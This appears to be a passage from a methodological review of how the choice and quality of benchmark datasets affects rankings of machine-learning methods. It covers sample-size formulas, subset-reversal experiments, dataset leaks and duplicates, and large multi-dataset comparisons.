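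This makes it possible to plan a comparison as doctors plan a clinical trial. If Δ is the average difference worth detecting and σ the standard deviation of the measured differences across datasets, the number of datasets needed is about

J = (t₁ + t₂)² × (σ/Δ)²,

where t₁ and t₂ depend on the acceptable risks of a false alarm and of a missed difference. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the squared sum is between 6 and 8 in most cases.

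Under the formula, detecting a 5-point difference takes 8 datasets if σ is 5 points and 27 if σ is 10 points. Detecting a 2-point difference with a σ of 10 points takes more than 150. Boulesteix and colleagues found standard deviations in this range in three published comparisons, which used 6, 7 and 11 datasets. They conclude that most published comparisons are too small. With ten datasets and a σ of 10 points, the chance of detecting a true 5-point difference is about 40%.

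Their own experiment on 50 gene-activity datasets shows how much σ matters. A classifier that used only 10 selected genes had an error rate 3.6 points lower on average than one that used all of them, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Selecting 20 genes instead of 10 lowered the error rate by a further 0.9 points, with a standard deviation of only 2. The evidence for the smaller gain was much stronger, with a p-value of 0.0002 compared with 0.009 for the larger one.

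Matteucci and Neumann use their definition of external validity, the probability that two runs of a study give similar results, to work out how large a study must be. They start by scoring how similar the results on any two datasets are. If the question is which learner wins, two datasets might have a similarity of 1 when the winner is the same and 0 when it is not. The distance between two runs of a study is then

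√(W₁ + W₂ − 2B),

where W₁ and W₂ are the average similarities within each run and B is the average similarity between the runs. With two learners and no ties, this is √2 times the difference between A's win rates in the two runs.

Matteucci and Neumann use one tolerance that allows these win rates to differ by up to 22 points. If A wins on 70% of the datasets in the population, each run needs about 32 datasets to meet that tolerance 95% of the time. Matteucci and Neumann prove that for large studies the distance between runs' results shrinks with the square root of the number of datasets, whatever the similarity measure. Reducing the tolerance to 11 points would therefore take about 130 datasets per run.

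A researcher does not know the win rate in advance, so they propose estimating the necessary size along the way:

1. Run the comparison on ten datasets.
2. Resample the results to imitate many pairs of smaller studies, and record how far apart the pairs are.
3. Use the square-root rule to calculate at what size 95% of pairs would be within the tolerance.
4. If that size is larger than the number of datasets so far, add ten more and repeat.

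They simulated this with existing results for 32 encoders, which turn categories such as city names into numbers. The procedure stopped after 20 datasets and estimated that 13 were enough. With 30 or 40 datasets, the estimate was 12.

Thirteen is encouragingly few, but a study can be repeatable in this sense without finding a winner. If every order of the encoders were equally common across datasets, two large studies would both find that even mix and count as similar. The measure can also be high because a test is uninformative. On some tasks in a large language-model benchmark, studies of any size agreed almost perfectly, which can happen when most models fail most of the subtasks and tie.

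### The population behind a p-value

All these calculations assume that the datasets are random draws from the target population, and benchmark datasets almost never are. Researchers mostly use datasets that others have already published. Boulesteix and colleagues assume random selection "for simplicity", but they doubt that it happens in practice, because a researcher's favourite database may contain too many small datasets or too many on one disease. Matteucci and Neumann limit their estimates to the pool of datasets in a study, unless that pool represents the problems of interest.

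A small p-value therefore describes an imaginary population, the one from which the suite would have been a random sample. It may differ from the target population in ways that favour one learner. Demšar simulated a researcher who leans towards datasets that suit a particular learner, by making the probability of choosing a dataset proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−kd)),

where d is the learner's lead on that dataset and k is the strength of the preference. At k = 15, a value that Demšar used, a dataset on which A leads by 5 points is about twice as likely to enter the suite as one on which A trails by 5.

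Suppose A leads by 5 points on half of a very large population and trails by 5 on the other half, so that neither learner is better. A suite of 100 datasets chosen this way would contain about 68 wins for A. The sign test would give a p-value of about 0.0004, and the 95% confidence interval for A's win rate would be roughly 58% to 77%, which excludes the true rate of 50%. Adding more datasets chosen the same way would narrow the interval around 68%.

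Similar datasets cause a different problem: a test that treats them as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. If 50 datasets form ten groups of five, and A's leads within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the estimate of A's average lead is only as precise as one from about 17 independent datasets.

Significance tests are therefore better at exposing weak comparisons than at confirming strong ones. If A wins on seven of ten datasets, it is still unclear which learner is better, even if the datasets are a perfect random sample, and the usual ways of choosing datasets seldom make the evidence stronger. If A wins on 70 of 100, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the researcher still has to show that the choice of datasets did not favour A.

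## Experiments that change the choice of datasets

The calculations in the previous section assume that researchers draw their datasets at random. Researchers can also measure directly how much the choice matters by taking several learners' scores on a large suite, leaving out some of the datasets, and checking whether a different learner ranks first on the rest. This takes almost no computation, because it reuses the existing scores.

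### Possible reversals and likely ones

Such an experiment can show whether any subset of the datasets favours a given learner, or how often a random subset does. The two results can be very different. Suppose B wins on nine of 13 datasets and A wins on the other four. The table counts the smaller suites on which A wins more datasets than B.

| Datasets in the smaller suite | Possible suites | Suites on which A leads | Share |
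|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 286 | 58 | 20% |
| 5 | 1,287 | 153 | 12% |
| 7 | 1,716 | 84 | 5% |
| 9 | 715 | 0 | 0% |

Someone who wants A to look better can choose from 84 suites of seven datasets that favour it. A researcher who picks seven datasets at random will name the wrong winner only about one time in 20. The existence of a favourable suite matters to readers who suspect that the datasets were picked for their results, but the share in the last column is more useful to everyone else.

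### The benchmark lottery

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues reported some of the best-known experiments of this kind in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021). They argued that a method's reputation depends partly on luck, because its strengths have to match the tasks its field happens to have adopted. They took existing results on several benchmark suites and ranked the models again on parts of each suite.

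One suite was SuperGLUE, a set of eight tasks that test language understanding. The researchers ranked 55 models by their mean score on every combination of tasks. Across the 70 possible combinations of four tasks, six different models came first, and the top three places were filled in almost 60 different ways.

Six winners in 70 combinations could mean that the wins were spread fairly evenly, or that one model won 65 times and five others won once each. The count is the same in both cases, so it shows only that reversals are possible. The figure for the top three also exaggerates the instability, because a single swap between second and third place counts as a new order.

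The researchers also ranked 32 image models on the 19 tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, which include recognising pets, reading medical scans and judging distances in simulated scenes. The average Kendall's tau between the ranking on a single task and the ranking on all 19 was about 0.60, which means that about 80% of pairs of models were in the same order on a typical task as on the whole suite. For some tasks tau was negative. Twelve different models came first on at least one task, and 20 came first on at least one of the 171 pairs of tasks.

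These single-task results are the least favourable cases, because one task is the smallest possible suite. Rankings from larger parts of the suite agreed more closely with the full ranking, but not always by much. The ranking on tasks about the structure of a scene, one of the suite's three categories, had a tau of about 0.7 with the full ranking, and each category had a different winner.

A third suite, Long Range Arena, compares eleven versions of the transformer on tasks with long inputs. Dehghani and colleagues named the winners for this suite. The table gives some of the results for five of its tasks.

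| Tasks counted | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying text | Linear Transformer | Performer | Transformer |
| Matching documents | Sparse Transformer | BigBird | Longformer |
| Nested list operations | Reformer | Synthesizer | Transformer |
| Classifying images | Sparse Transformer | Performer | Transformer |
| Tracing paths | Performer | Linformer | Linear Transformer |
| All except tracing paths | Transformer | BigBird | Longformer |
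| All except list operations | Sparse Transformer | Performer | BigBird |
| All five | BigBird | Transformer | Longformer |

BigBird has the best overall score without winning any single task, because the score is a mean and BigBird does fairly well on everything. Removing one task is enough to put another model first. Across the 26 combinations of tasks that the paper lists, seven of the eleven models come first at least once, and BigBird comes first in nine.

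However, when Dehghani and colleagues looked more closely at ten SuperGLUE models, three never reached the top five on any of the combinations of tasks they listed. They concluded that benchmark suites are quite good at filtering out models that do poorly on most tasks. The choice of tasks mainly affects the order of the better models.

### Choosing datasets to suit a method

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much an author could gain by choosing which datasets to report. Forecasting methods predict the next values of a series, such as monthly sales or hourly traffic. Papers that introduce such methods typically use three to six datasets. The researchers ran 13 methods, seven classical and six based on neural networks, on what they count as 13 datasets, although their list has 14 entries. For each method, they looked for the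 subsets of the datasets on which it ranked highest.

Depending on which four datasets were chosen, six of the 13 methods (46%) could appear the best and ten (77%) could appear in the top three. With three datasets, the numbers rose to seven and twelve. With six, ten methods could still appear in the top three.

Methods with uneven results were the easiest to promote by choosing datasets selectively. Informer and TCN, two neural networks, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. With the right selection, Informer could come first on a suite of five datasets and TCN on a suite of six. ETS, a classical method that tracks a series' level, trend and seasonal pattern, had one of the two best median ranks, and its rank varied much less across datasets.

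These percentages, like the 84 suites in the example above, describe what is possible. They do not mean that 46% of published winners are false, or that a random choice of four datasets gives the wrong winner 46% of the time. According to the paper's abstract, using six datasets instead of three reduces the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. This sounds like a claim about typical suites, but the paper does not explain how the figure was calculated, so the random draws described below are safer evidence.

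The study also predates the large pretrained forecasting models that now lead the field. Rankings are still unstable with these models. In *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark that scores twelve models on new data every week, the lead moved among four of them over four weeks.

Roque and colleagues use "cherry-picking" for both random and deliberate selection of unrepresentative datasets. An intermediate case is a researcher who, without meaning to deceive, keeps adjusting the comparison until the result looks right. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* simulates this behaviour using existing results for 13 methods of predicting cancer patients' survival on 18 datasets. There are nine ways to choose the datasets, two measures of performance, four ways to fill in missing results and four ways to combine scores, which make 288 possible analyses.

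Across all 288 analyses, eight methods came first at least once, and four more came second. Hardly anyone would try every combination, so the researchers also changed one choice at a time, each time keeping the option that most helped a favoured method. This brought eight of the 13 methods to the best rank they could reach in any of the 288. Eleven methods needed no more than two changes. A reader of the finished paper would see a single reasonable-looking analysis and could not tell whether its author chose it before or after seeing the results.

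### Random subsets

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent experiment, which measured how often random suites of datasets mislead. The researchers compared learners that use recordings of earlier behaviour to work out how to act, for example how to move a simulated robot's joints. They trained ten learners on 57 such datasets, usually with 200 different settings for each learner on each dataset. They then averaged the best quarter of the runs, so a learner seldom lost merely because its settings were poor.

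The researchers ranked the learners by the average of the middle half of their scores and by their average shortfall from the performance in the recordings. Across all 57 datasets, a learner called ACT, which predicts several actions at a time, came first on both measures. The researchers then drew 2,000 random subsets of the datasets at each of several sizes and counted how often another learner came first on both.

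| Datasets in the subset | Draws with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |
| 25 | about 10% |

The rates leave out draws in which the two measures disagreed about the winner, so ACT must have lost its lead on at least one measure at least as often as they indicate, and probably more often. If all ten learners were equally good, however, about 90% of random suites would put a learner other than ACT first. A suite of ten datasets therefore provides useful evidence about which learner is best, but doesn't settle the question.

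Omi and colleagues also searched their random draws for suites that favoured particular learners. They found a suite of ten datasets on which Decision Transformer clearly ranks first, and one of twelve on which BCQ does. These sizes are realistic, since the paper that introduced Decision Transformer used twelve datasets of this type. Even when about three-quarters of random suites of a given size agree with the full suite, a deliberate search can still find suites of that size with other winners.

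Research groups often choose datasets because they are at hand, rather than at random or to get a particular result. A robotics group may have only recordings of people operating its robots, for example. To study this, the researchers divided the 57 datasets by who or what had produced the recordings. ACT came first on recordings of people, BCQ on recordings of scripted controllers, and Decision Transformer on recordings of programs that had learned by imitation.

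Rankings from different sources had an average tau of about 0.17, compared with 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes. This suggests that the source matters beyond the effect of having few datasets, but the difference is weak evidence by itself because four of the five groups contained only four to eight datasets. The low figure for random groups is just as striking, because it shows that small suites agree poorly with one another even when their datasets are chosen at random.

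### Datasets compared with other choices

*Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues, 2026) compares how the choice of datasets and three other decisions affect a ranking. The researchers ran seven simple anomaly detectors, which look for unusual records such as fraudulent payments, on 690 datasets. They normally used a random 100 datasets for each ranking.

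They then varied one decision at a time and left the rest fixed. The decisions were the choice of datasets, which of two accuracy measures to report, the settings of each detector's adjustable parameters, and the random seeds. To measure how much each decision typically moved a detector's rank, they calculated the standard deviation of each detector's rank and averaged it over the seven detectors.

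The datasets and the settings changed the ranking most, the accuracy measure changed it less, and the seeds hardly changed it. The researchers therefore advise that, if computing time is short, it should go to a wider range of datasets before adding seeds or closely related measures.

The typical movement was about 0.34 ranks, while the seven detectors' average ranks ran only from 3.37 for the best to 4.88 for the worst. If the detectors were evenly spaced over this range, neighbours would be about 0.25 ranks apart, less than the typical movement. Neighbours would therefore often change places, but the best and worst would rarely change places with each other.

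Five of the seven detectors each came first in more than 10% of the 1,016 settings tested. Of the other two, one came first once and the other never did. A detector that wins in 10% of settings has a 57% chance of winning at least once in eight settings picked at random, so a developer who quietly tests a few settings before choosing one will often find a flattering result.

More datasets made the ranking steadier, but only up to a point. If a detector enters a comparison with a poor setting, it takes that setting to every dataset, so the harm doesn't average out. Suppose that the choice of 100 datasets moves ranks by 0.3 and the settings move them by 0.15. If the two effects are independent, their squares add up, and the total is

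√(0.3² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.34.

Four times as many datasets would halve the first part to 0.15 and reduce the total to 0.21, but adding more could never bring the total below 0.15. These invented figures illustrate why the gains in the experiment levelled off. Klüttermann and colleagues recommend using at least 200 datasets, which brought the total movement down to about 0.2 in their tests, and checking how much the result depends on the settings.

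The number 200 depends on their detectors and datasets. Simple detectors have few settings to adjust, and the researchers expect neural networks to be more sensitive. Comparing learners that differ more clearly would require fewer datasets.

In the survival study, the accuracy measure and the datasets were the two choices that changed the ranking most. One of its measures assessed only whether a method put patients in the right order of risk, while the other also assessed whether the predicted probabilities were accurate. The two measures in the anomaly study both assess how well a detector separates unusual records from normal ones, so it is less surprising that they usually agreed.

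### Why the full suite is not the truth

All these experiments treat the ranking on the full suite as correct, but the full suite is itself a sample, and its ranking also has errors. If most of its datasets are of one kind, a subset that gives a different ranking may be closer to how the algorithms rank on the target population.

The disagreement in the table of random draws must shrink to zero as the subsets grow, partly because larger subsets share more datasets with the full suite they are compared with. A subset of all 57 datasets would agree with the suite perfectly, however unreliable the ranking was.

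The size of this effect is easy to work out for a mean score. Let D be the standard deviation of A's measured lead across datasets. For a random subset of n datasets from a suite of N, the difference between A's mean lead on the subset and on the full suite has a variance of

D² × (1/n − 1/N).

For n fresh datasets from the same population, the variance of the difference from the full suite would be

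D² × (1/n + 1/N).

With n = 25 and N = 57, the standard deviations are 0.15D and 0.24D, so a fresh suite would typically differ from the full one 1.6 times as much as a subset does. Omi and colleagues' rate of about 10% for 25 datasets therefore probably underestimates how often a new suite of 25 would produce a different winner. Fresh datasets might also differ more than random draws from one population would, since the 57 datasets come from only 30 families of tasks.

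*STRABLE* (2026), a study of learning from tables that contain both text and numbers, avoids the overlap by comparing subsets with no datasets in common. It has 108 tables and results for 445 pipelines, each combining a learner with a way of turning text into numbers. Random splits into two suites of 54 tables gave rankings with an average tau of about 0.86, which means that the two rankings disagreed on about 7% of pairs of pipelines.

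The researchers used the same comparison to estimate how closely the full suite's ranking matches the ranking on the whole population. Rankings from two separate suites differ more from each other than either does from the population ranking, because both contain errors. The disagreement, 1 − tau, should be twice as large in the long run, but the researchers put the factor at about 1.41 for suites of finite size. They extrapolated a tau of about 0.90 between two suites of 108 tables, which is a disagreement of 0.10. Dividing this by 1.41 gives about 0.07, so tau between the full suite and the population is about 0.93.

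This is reassuring for suites with about a hundred datasets, but the result applies only to the population that the 108 tables randomly sample. When the researchers compared rankings on the third of the tables with the fewest words per cell and the third with the most, tau fell to about 0.09. A user whose tables consist mainly of long comments could learn almost nothing from the ranking on tables of short codes, however many such tables the suite contained.

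A suite can be large enough to give a stable ranking, but that ranking can still be wrong for a particular user. Small suites chosen to keep the full suite's ranking, as in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026), have the same limitation.

### How much comes from near-ties

A change of winner matters less if the two learners were almost level to begin with. Suppose that A's lead over B has a standard deviation of 5 points across datasets and roughly follows a bell curve. The chance that a random suite puts B ahead on the mean score then depends on A's true average lead:

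| A's true average lead | Suite of 12 datasets | Suite of 50 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 36% | 24% |
| 3 points | 2% | almost 0% |

In the first row, the winner is still uncertain even with 50 datasets, but someone who picks the wrong learner loses only half a point on average. Counting how often the winner differs gives this mistake the same weight as one that loses 3 points.

Comparisons that include many similar models have many near-ties. Several of the 55 SuperGLUE models were variants of one design that differed in details such as how the network sets its starting values, so some small gaps were to be expected. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies* gives small performance differences as one possible reason why its own rankings were unstable, and adds that analysing the sizes of the differences might be much more stable.

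Kendall's tau can be high even when closely matched models swap places, because most pairs in a long ranking are far apart and easy to order. *PubTables-v2* (2025), a benchmark for extracting tables from documents, gives an example, although it varied the number of test pages within one dataset rather than the datasets. With only 63 pages, about 90% of all pairs of models kept their order, but only 67% of adjacent pairs did, and the complete ranking stayed the same in fewer than 1% of draws. Most users care about the first few places, where they are often choosing between adjacent models.

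Near-ties explain only some of the policy-learning results. Scores are scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and the performance in the recordings gets 1. Twenty-eight of the 57 datasets are MuJoCo tasks, in which simulated bodies walk, swim or balance. Seven of the ten learners score between 1.017 and 1.035 on these tasks, with margins of error of about 0.03 to 0.05, so any ranking of those seven on MuJoCo alone is largely a matter of chance.

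On the six AntMaze datasets, where a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, ACT scores 0.878, Decision Transformer 0.558 and BCQ 0.499. But on one dataset from PointMaze, a simpler navigation task, BCQ scores 0.770 and ACT 0.459, a gap much larger than the margins of error, which are less than 0.05.

The algorithm that wins a benchmark suite can therefore depend on how many datasets of each kind the suite includes, even if every score is precise. The loss from choosing the wrong algorithm also depends on the kind of dataset. Choosing BCQ over ACT would lower the score by about 0.02 on the MuJoCo tasks, where BCQ scores 1.017 and ACT 1.035, but by almost 0.4 on AntMaze.

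## What the standard dataset collections contain and how they are used

The experiments in the previous section reshuffled datasets that were already in a collection. A random subset of a skewed collection is on average just as skewed, so these experiments cannot reveal which learning problems are missing from the collection. To find those, researchers have to examine the collections themselves.

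### How a dataset gets into a collection

One of the oldest collections is the UCI Machine Learning Repository at the University of California, Irvine, which dates from the 1980s. It holds donated datasets that anyone can download. OpenML is a newer site where anyone can upload a dataset. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, who curate such a repository, note in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) that researchers often pick a dataset for its format rather than its subject, and that checking quality is hard when the data come from so many fields. Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues find in *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* (2025) that researchers tend to take the quality of the data for granted, although most repositories do little to control it.

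Before anyone can test a learner on a dataset, somebody must have collected and labelled the data, had permission to publish them and thought of offering them to machine-learning researchers. Compilers of benchmark suites then filter the available datasets further. *PMLB* (Olson, La Cava and colleagues, 2017) assembled 165 classification datasets and left out any with missing values. It notes that many public datasets go unused because they are too much work to prepare. *TabArena* had to reject datasets from Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction contests, because of their licences, although most would otherwise have suited the benchmark well.

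These collections are not random samples. In a random sample, every problem has a known chance of selection, so researchers can give less weight to the kinds that are more likely to be selected. Nobody knows the chance that a bank's fraud records will end up on OpenML, and for many problems it is zero. The filters can also favour particular learners. For example, leaving out datasets with missing values removes any advantage of a learner that handles them well.

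### Early evidence of easy and similar datasets

Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested rules that use only one feature. On 16 commonly used datasets, these rules were nearly as accurate as the decision trees produced by C4.5. If one feature is nearly enough, a learner that combines features skilfully has little room to improve accuracy. Many problems outside the collections may be just as simple, so Holte's result does not show that the datasets were unrepresentative.

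*Learner excellence biased by data set selection* (Macià, Bernadó-Mansilla and colleagues, 2013) argues that researchers test on small sets of datasets without analysing them first, so a property of the data may favour one learner without anyone noticing. It proposes measuring each dataset's complexity before using it. *Towards UCI+* (Macià and Bernadó-Mansilla, 2014) examines the type, complexity and use of the UCI datasets. It recommends a new repository with a representative sample of real problems and some artificial ones.

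Olson and colleagues measured how varied their 165 datasets were by recording meta-features such as the number of examples, the number of features and the class balance, then using a program to sort the datasets into five groups. Two groups held most of the datasets and differed mainly in whether the datasets had two classes or more than two. One group contained datasets with very uneven classes, another contained three datasets with unusually many features, and the last contained a single dataset with nearly 500,000 examples. Most of the 165 datasets had fewer than 5,000 examples.

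They also ran 13 learners on every dataset. The best learner reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on each class) of at least 0.9 on 87 of the 165 datasets. All the learners scored about the same on a fairly large share of the datasets. Such datasets make a suite larger but hardly help to rank the learners.

Olson and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks are not diverse enough to compare learners properly. Earlier studies of UCI reached the same conclusion, including one that mapped datasets by their measured properties. But a diverse suite may not be representative. If most real problems are small and have balanced classes, a representative suite will consist mostly of such datasets, and adding unusual ones to fill the gaps will make it less representative. A suite's meta-features cannot show whether it is representative without comparable figures for the target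 population.

### Tasks that nobody needed solved

*TabArena* selected 51 datasets after checking 1,053 candidates by hand. It kept only nine of the 72 datasets in OpenML-CC18, a widely used suite.

The compilers removed 254 of the 1,053 datasets because they were alternative versions of others, and 180 of those came from two families of artificial formulas. Other datasets were outdated. At least 16 were images of handwritten digits or letters, which nobody would now give to a learner designed for tables. The compilers could date 142 of the datasets with fewer than 500 training examples, and only four of those were from after 2010.

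The compilers stopped at the first reason for exclusion they noticed, and some reasons, such as licences, have no bearing on whether a dataset ranks learners correctly. The exclusion of 95% of the datasets therefore doesn't show that 95% of them were faulty. *Beyond IID* (2026), a later benchmark, also excludes some datasets for reasons unrelated to how well they rank learners. It leaves out the Pima Indian Diabetes dataset as a case where the people who supplied or created the data asked that it not be used for machine learning.

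Of the 119 datasets that passed every other filter, 68 were unsuitable for a random split into training and test data, but earlier benchmarks had still compared algorithms using random splits. If a bank wants to predict next year's defaults, for instance, a random split lets the learner train on loans made after the ones it is tested on.

*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) traces the origins of all 128 datasets in the UCR archive, the standard collection for classifying time series (measurements in a fixed order, such as a heartbeat trace). Language-model agents did much of the reading, and the researchers settled the disputed cases. They found that the labels in 52 datasets did not correspond to a real prediction problem. The table shows how this happened, with five datasets counted twice.

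| Origin of the task | Datasets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The label is a detail of the recording | 13 | Telling winter from summer in Italian electricity demand |
| The label is the source of the recording | 14 | Telling which of 52 pigs produced an airway-pressure trace |
| The curators substituted their own question | 13 | Telling a whole house's electricity use from that of two appliances |
| Researchers staged or simulated the data | 17 | Telling whether an actor is drawing a gun or pointing |

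The pig recordings came from a study of whether such measurements could reveal internal bleeding. A learner that recognises individual pigs well may be poor at detecting bleeding, because it has to rely on features that stay the same in each animal. Still, an artificial task can separate strong learners from weak ones. Swelam and colleagues consider the archive a reasonable tool for comparing algorithms, but they object to treating its overall scores as evidence of how well a learner would do in practice.

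The archive also includes three pig datasets from the same study and four versions of the gun-drawing task. If a learner happens to suit the gun-drawing task, an average over all 128 datasets counts that advantage four times.

### Datasets that don't test the intended skill

Graph learning uses data whose items are linked, such as web pages, so a dataset is a good test of it only if the links help. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers. In 57.3% of the papers that reported results on the Cornell dataset, every method tested except plain neural networks, which ignore the links, scored below the best known plain network.

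That comparison is somewhat unfair to the graph methods, because it sets the methods in one paper against the best result for a plain network in any paper, including later ones. *No Metric to Rule Them All* (Coupette, Wayland and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more direct test, which is to retrain a model on copies of a dataset in which the links are missing, random or complete (every item linked to every other), and to do the same with the items' features. If the scores with and without the real links do not differ significantly, the links probably contain nothing useful for the task that the features lack.

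Time-series anomaly detection, the search for unusual stretches in a series of measurements, has a similar problem. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) reports Wu and Keogh's argument that a single line of code can find the anomalies in most of the commonly used series. According to *PaAno* (2026), some points labelled as anomalies look just like normal ones, and some datasets have anomalies only at the end of a series. A detector could do well on those datasets by flagging points more readily towards the end.

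Newer collections fix only part of this. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) uses TSB-AD, a larger, recent benchmark, but leaves out several of its datasets because they still have these flaws. The older datasets also remain in use. *HCFM* (2026), which introduces a new detector, cites the criticism and tests on a 250-series archive that Wu and Keogh proposed as a remedy. But for series that record several measurements at once, it uses SMAP, MSL, PSM and SMD, all of which *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* lists as flawed.

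### Copies and leaks

If a test example also appears in the training data, a learner can get it right from memory. Swelam and colleagues found exact copies in 17 of the 128 UCR datasets. In another 24, the training and test data overlapped in other ways, such as including recordings of the same people when the task called for new people. For 65 more, there was too little information to check.

Test series that have a copy in the training data raise a classifier's score more when the other test series are hard. In a dataset called Crop, 16% of the test series have a copy. MiniRocket, a fast time-series classifier, gets 99.2% of these right but only 72.2% of the others, so the copies raise its overall score by about 4.4 points, to about 76.6%. In PowerCons, 37% have a copy, but MiniRocket gets 99.1% of the others right, so the copies add only about 0.3 points.

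Sometimes the benchmark's own code creates the copies. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026) examines ADBench, which has 47 datasets. ADBench's code enlarges each dataset with fewer than 1,000 records by drawing 1,000 records from it at random, with repeats allowed, and only then splits off the test data. If a dataset has 300 records and 700 of the 1,000 draws go into training, the chance that a given test record has a copy there is

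1 − (1 − 1/300)⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Twelve datasets have copies of test records in their training data, covering 88.5% of the test records on average. This especially distorts the scores of detectors that measure a record's distance from its neighbours, because a test record with a copy has a neighbour at distance zero.

Language models can learn the answers to a task during pretraining, before they are given the task's own training data. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) finds some form of contamination in eight of the ten datasets on which Tabula-8B, a language model for tables, scored highest. One task depended on matching dates to days of the week. Its dataset was not in the model's training data, but 844 unrelated records there paired dates with their weekdays. Because the study deliberately selected the highest scores, its contamination rate probably does not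 apply to the whole benchmark.

### How researchers use the collections

Most papers use only a few datasets. Liao and colleagues counted the datasets in 103 randomly chosen papers from four leading conferences between 2016 and 2021. The average was 4.1, and more than 65% used three or fewer. Even if a new learner wins on all three datasets, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.25. Dedicated benchmarking studies can be much larger. The 13 that *TabArena* drew on used between 8 and 450 datasets each.

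Different papers also tend to use the same datasets. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues measured this using records from Papers With Code, a website that links papers to the datasets they use. For each of 133 research areas, they calculated the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally often and 1 if they use only one. By 2020 the median was 0.60. An area with five datasets would have this value if one dataset accounted for 68% of the uses and the others for 8% each. After adjusting for each area's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The trend was weaker in language research.

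In the median research area, researchers used a dataset made for a different task about 58% of the time. The figure was 72% in computer vision and 27% in language research. Only 7.5% of papers on generating images used a dataset made for that purpose. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 recorded uses.

Koch and colleagues point out that some concentration on a few datasets is useful, because researchers need common datasets to compare their results. But it also makes agreement between papers weaker evidence than it seems. If twenty papers test similar learners on the same three datasets, their results cover only three problems.

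Criticism of a dataset doesn't always reduce its use. Ritzert tracked a group of small graph datasets, including Cornell, that researchers had criticised for data leaks and for being too easy to solve without using the links. Among the 2025 conference papers that used at least one of five common groups of graph datasets, 42.4% used this group, and the share had been rising.

Researchers reuse old scores as well as old datasets. Tschalzev and colleagues retrained a plain neural network on the 36 datasets of the TabZilla benchmark, tuning it more thoroughly than the original study had. Its average rank improved from 10.79 to 2.1, ahead of every score in that study. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, did better still after the same tuning. Several papers had compared their new methods only with the original scores, so they could have reported an improvement even if their methods were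 no better.

### When a flaw changes a ranking

A flaw in a dataset changes the ranking of learners only if it affects some more than others. Longjohn and colleagues report that one of UCI's best-known datasets, on German bank customers, has had wrong descriptions for eight of its features since 1994. For example, the housing code described as "owns" means "rents". These errors could badly mislead someone who wants to know why a customer was refused credit, but a learner is trained on the same codes either way, so its accuracy does not change.

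A more serious mistake involved UCI's liver-disorders dataset. Its last column only marks which rows are for training and which are for testing, but many highly cited papers used it as the label to predict. Rankings from those papers therefore compare how well learners predict the train-test split.

Copies can reverse a ranking if one learner memorises more than another. Suppose 16% of the test examples have a copy in the training data. Learner A gets 99% of these right and 70% of the others, while learner B gets 80% and 73%. Overall, A scores 74.6% and B scores 74.1%, so A ranks higher although B is three points better on new examples. Swelam and colleagues tested the effect of copies only on MiniRocket, so their audit does not show whether any ranking in the archive is wrong for this reason.

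Gaps in a collection are harder to assess than flaws in a dataset. An audit can show that a suite has few large datasets or none with missing values, but researchers have to run the learners on the missing kinds of problem to find out whether the gaps affect which one wins. Li did this for one benchmark by restoring the word meanings it had left out.

Tschalzev and colleagues studied a popular suite of tabular datasets in which they and an earlier team had found six target leaks, which are features that give away the answer. Removing these features lowered the scores of all four learners they tested and often changed how the learners ranked on the affected dataset. Simple preparation, such as adding the time between two dates to a table of taxi rides, had a similar effect on some other datasets.

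These reversals are on individual datasets, and the closer the overall result, the more they can affect it. In a suite of 45 datasets, six reversals could turn a lead of 25 wins to 20 into a defeat by 19 to 26. A lead of 29 to 16 would, at worst, shrink to 23 to 22.

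## Comparisons across dozens or hundreds of datasets

Researchers often conclude from benchmarks that no learner dominates. After a test on five datasets, this may only mean that the results are too noisy to identify a winner. With a hundred datasets, researchers can separately test whether any learner is best on every dataset and whether any beats its rivals on most of them.

### 179 classifiers on 121 datasets

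The best-known large comparison is *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?* (Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues, 2014), which tested 179 learners on 121 datasets, nearly all from the UCI repository. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees grown on random variations of the data, had the best average rank, 32.9 out of 179. Another version of the random forest came second. A support vector machine, which is trained to separate the classes by the widest margin, came third with 36.8.

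The winning forest was the most accurate learner on only 12 of the 121 datasets. The kernel extreme learning machine, a type of neural network, was the most accurate on 16, although its average rank was worse. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues connect this with the no-free-lunch theorem, but the theorem implies nothing about 121 particular datasets. Coming first among 179 learners is also hard, especially when some of them are near-copies of the winner. If all 179 had the same chance, each would come first on fewer than one dataset on average.

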